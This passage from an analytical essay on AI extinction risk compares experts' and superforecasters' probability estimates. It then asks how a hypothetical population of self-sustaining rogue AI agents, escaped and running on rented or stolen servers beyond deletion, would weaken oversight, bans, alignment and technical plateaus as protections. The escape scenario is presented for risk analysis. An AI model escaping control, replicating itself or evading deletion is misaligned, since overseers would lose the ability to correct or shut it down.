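| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Up to 20% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction | Next decade |
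| Median AI expert, 2022 | 3% | Human extinction | By 2100 |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | Human extinction | By 2100 |

In the same tournament, the experts' median forecast was 3 per cent for extinction caused by AI and 12 per cent for an AI catastrophe, which could fall short of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38 and 2.13 per cent. Amodei's 25 per cent could therefore be compatible with a much lower estimate of extinction.

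The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If the chance of extinction were 10 per cent in every decade until 2100, the total would be more than 50 per cent. Hubinger may not expect the risk to stay constant, though. Someone who thinks most of the danger will come with the first superintelligent systems might expect the risk to fall if we survive them.

These figures are subjective estimates. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, says much the same. Axios adds that people inside an AI company can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament considered the question more systematically, but they had no record of predicting events this far ahead, and their forecasts are now four years old.

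None of the figures includes an estimate of how much of the danger would come from self-sustaining AI. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. But superintelligence would be far more powerful than an agent renting servers.

How much the same news would change people's estimates depends on where they start. If the arrival of a self-sustaining AI doubled the odds of extinction for everyone, someone at 15 per cent, the middle of Hinton's range, would go to 26 per cent. The median superforecaster would go from 0.38 to 0.76 per cent, and might reasonably remain unworried.

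### Which hopes of survival would it weaken?

One can also start from the reasons for thinking that humanity will survive, and ask which of them a rogue population would damage. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: people ban research that would make it extremely powerful.
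- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying us.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us.

They treat these as layers of protection, any one of which would be enough to prevent doom. To estimate the chance of doom, they judge how likely each layer is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, then multiply those chances. By doom they mean extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. AI systems that merely governed us wouldn't count.

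A rogue population would most directly weaken oversight. If people couldn't find and delete agents of modest ability, they would have less reason to think they could disable much stronger ones. Cappelen and colleagues argue that more powerful AI needs more reliable safeguards, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make them. But a company can monitor a powerful model in its own data centre much more closely than anyone can monitor thousands of rented servers, so failing to remove the weaker agents wouldn't prove that oversight had failed everywhere.

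The arrival of a self-sustaining AI could weaken a ban on AI development or make one more likely. In this story, a ban has to last for thousands of years to protect us, and rogue agents could undermine it just as they could undermine a shorter pause. However, one of the main obstacles to a ban is that people don't agree that AI threatens their existence, and an outbreak might persuade them. Cappelen and colleagues suggest using AI accidents to win support for a ban. But even a frightening accident wouldn't remove each country's incentive to continue while the others stopped.

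The event would affect the other two layers mainly through what we learned from it. We would learn little about whether alignment works if the AI were following its developer's instructions perfectly, but an escape against everyone's wishes would be a much worse sign. A self-sustaining AI wouldn't make the science of superintelligence any easier, but a technical plateau would protect us less if AI had become dangerous before reaching it. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of human-level AIs in control of the economy and weapons might be enough to destroy us. Agents running on stolen or rented computers would still be far from that control.

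Suppose each of the four layers has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all four fail is then about 6 per cent. If a rogue population raised the failure rate of oversight to 70 per cent and of a ban to 60 per cent, the total would rise to 10.5 per cent. If oversight still failed at 70 per cent, but the outbreak made a ban more likely and cut its failure rate to 40 per cent, the total would be 7 per cent. In this example, most of the increase depends on how people respond to the outbreak.
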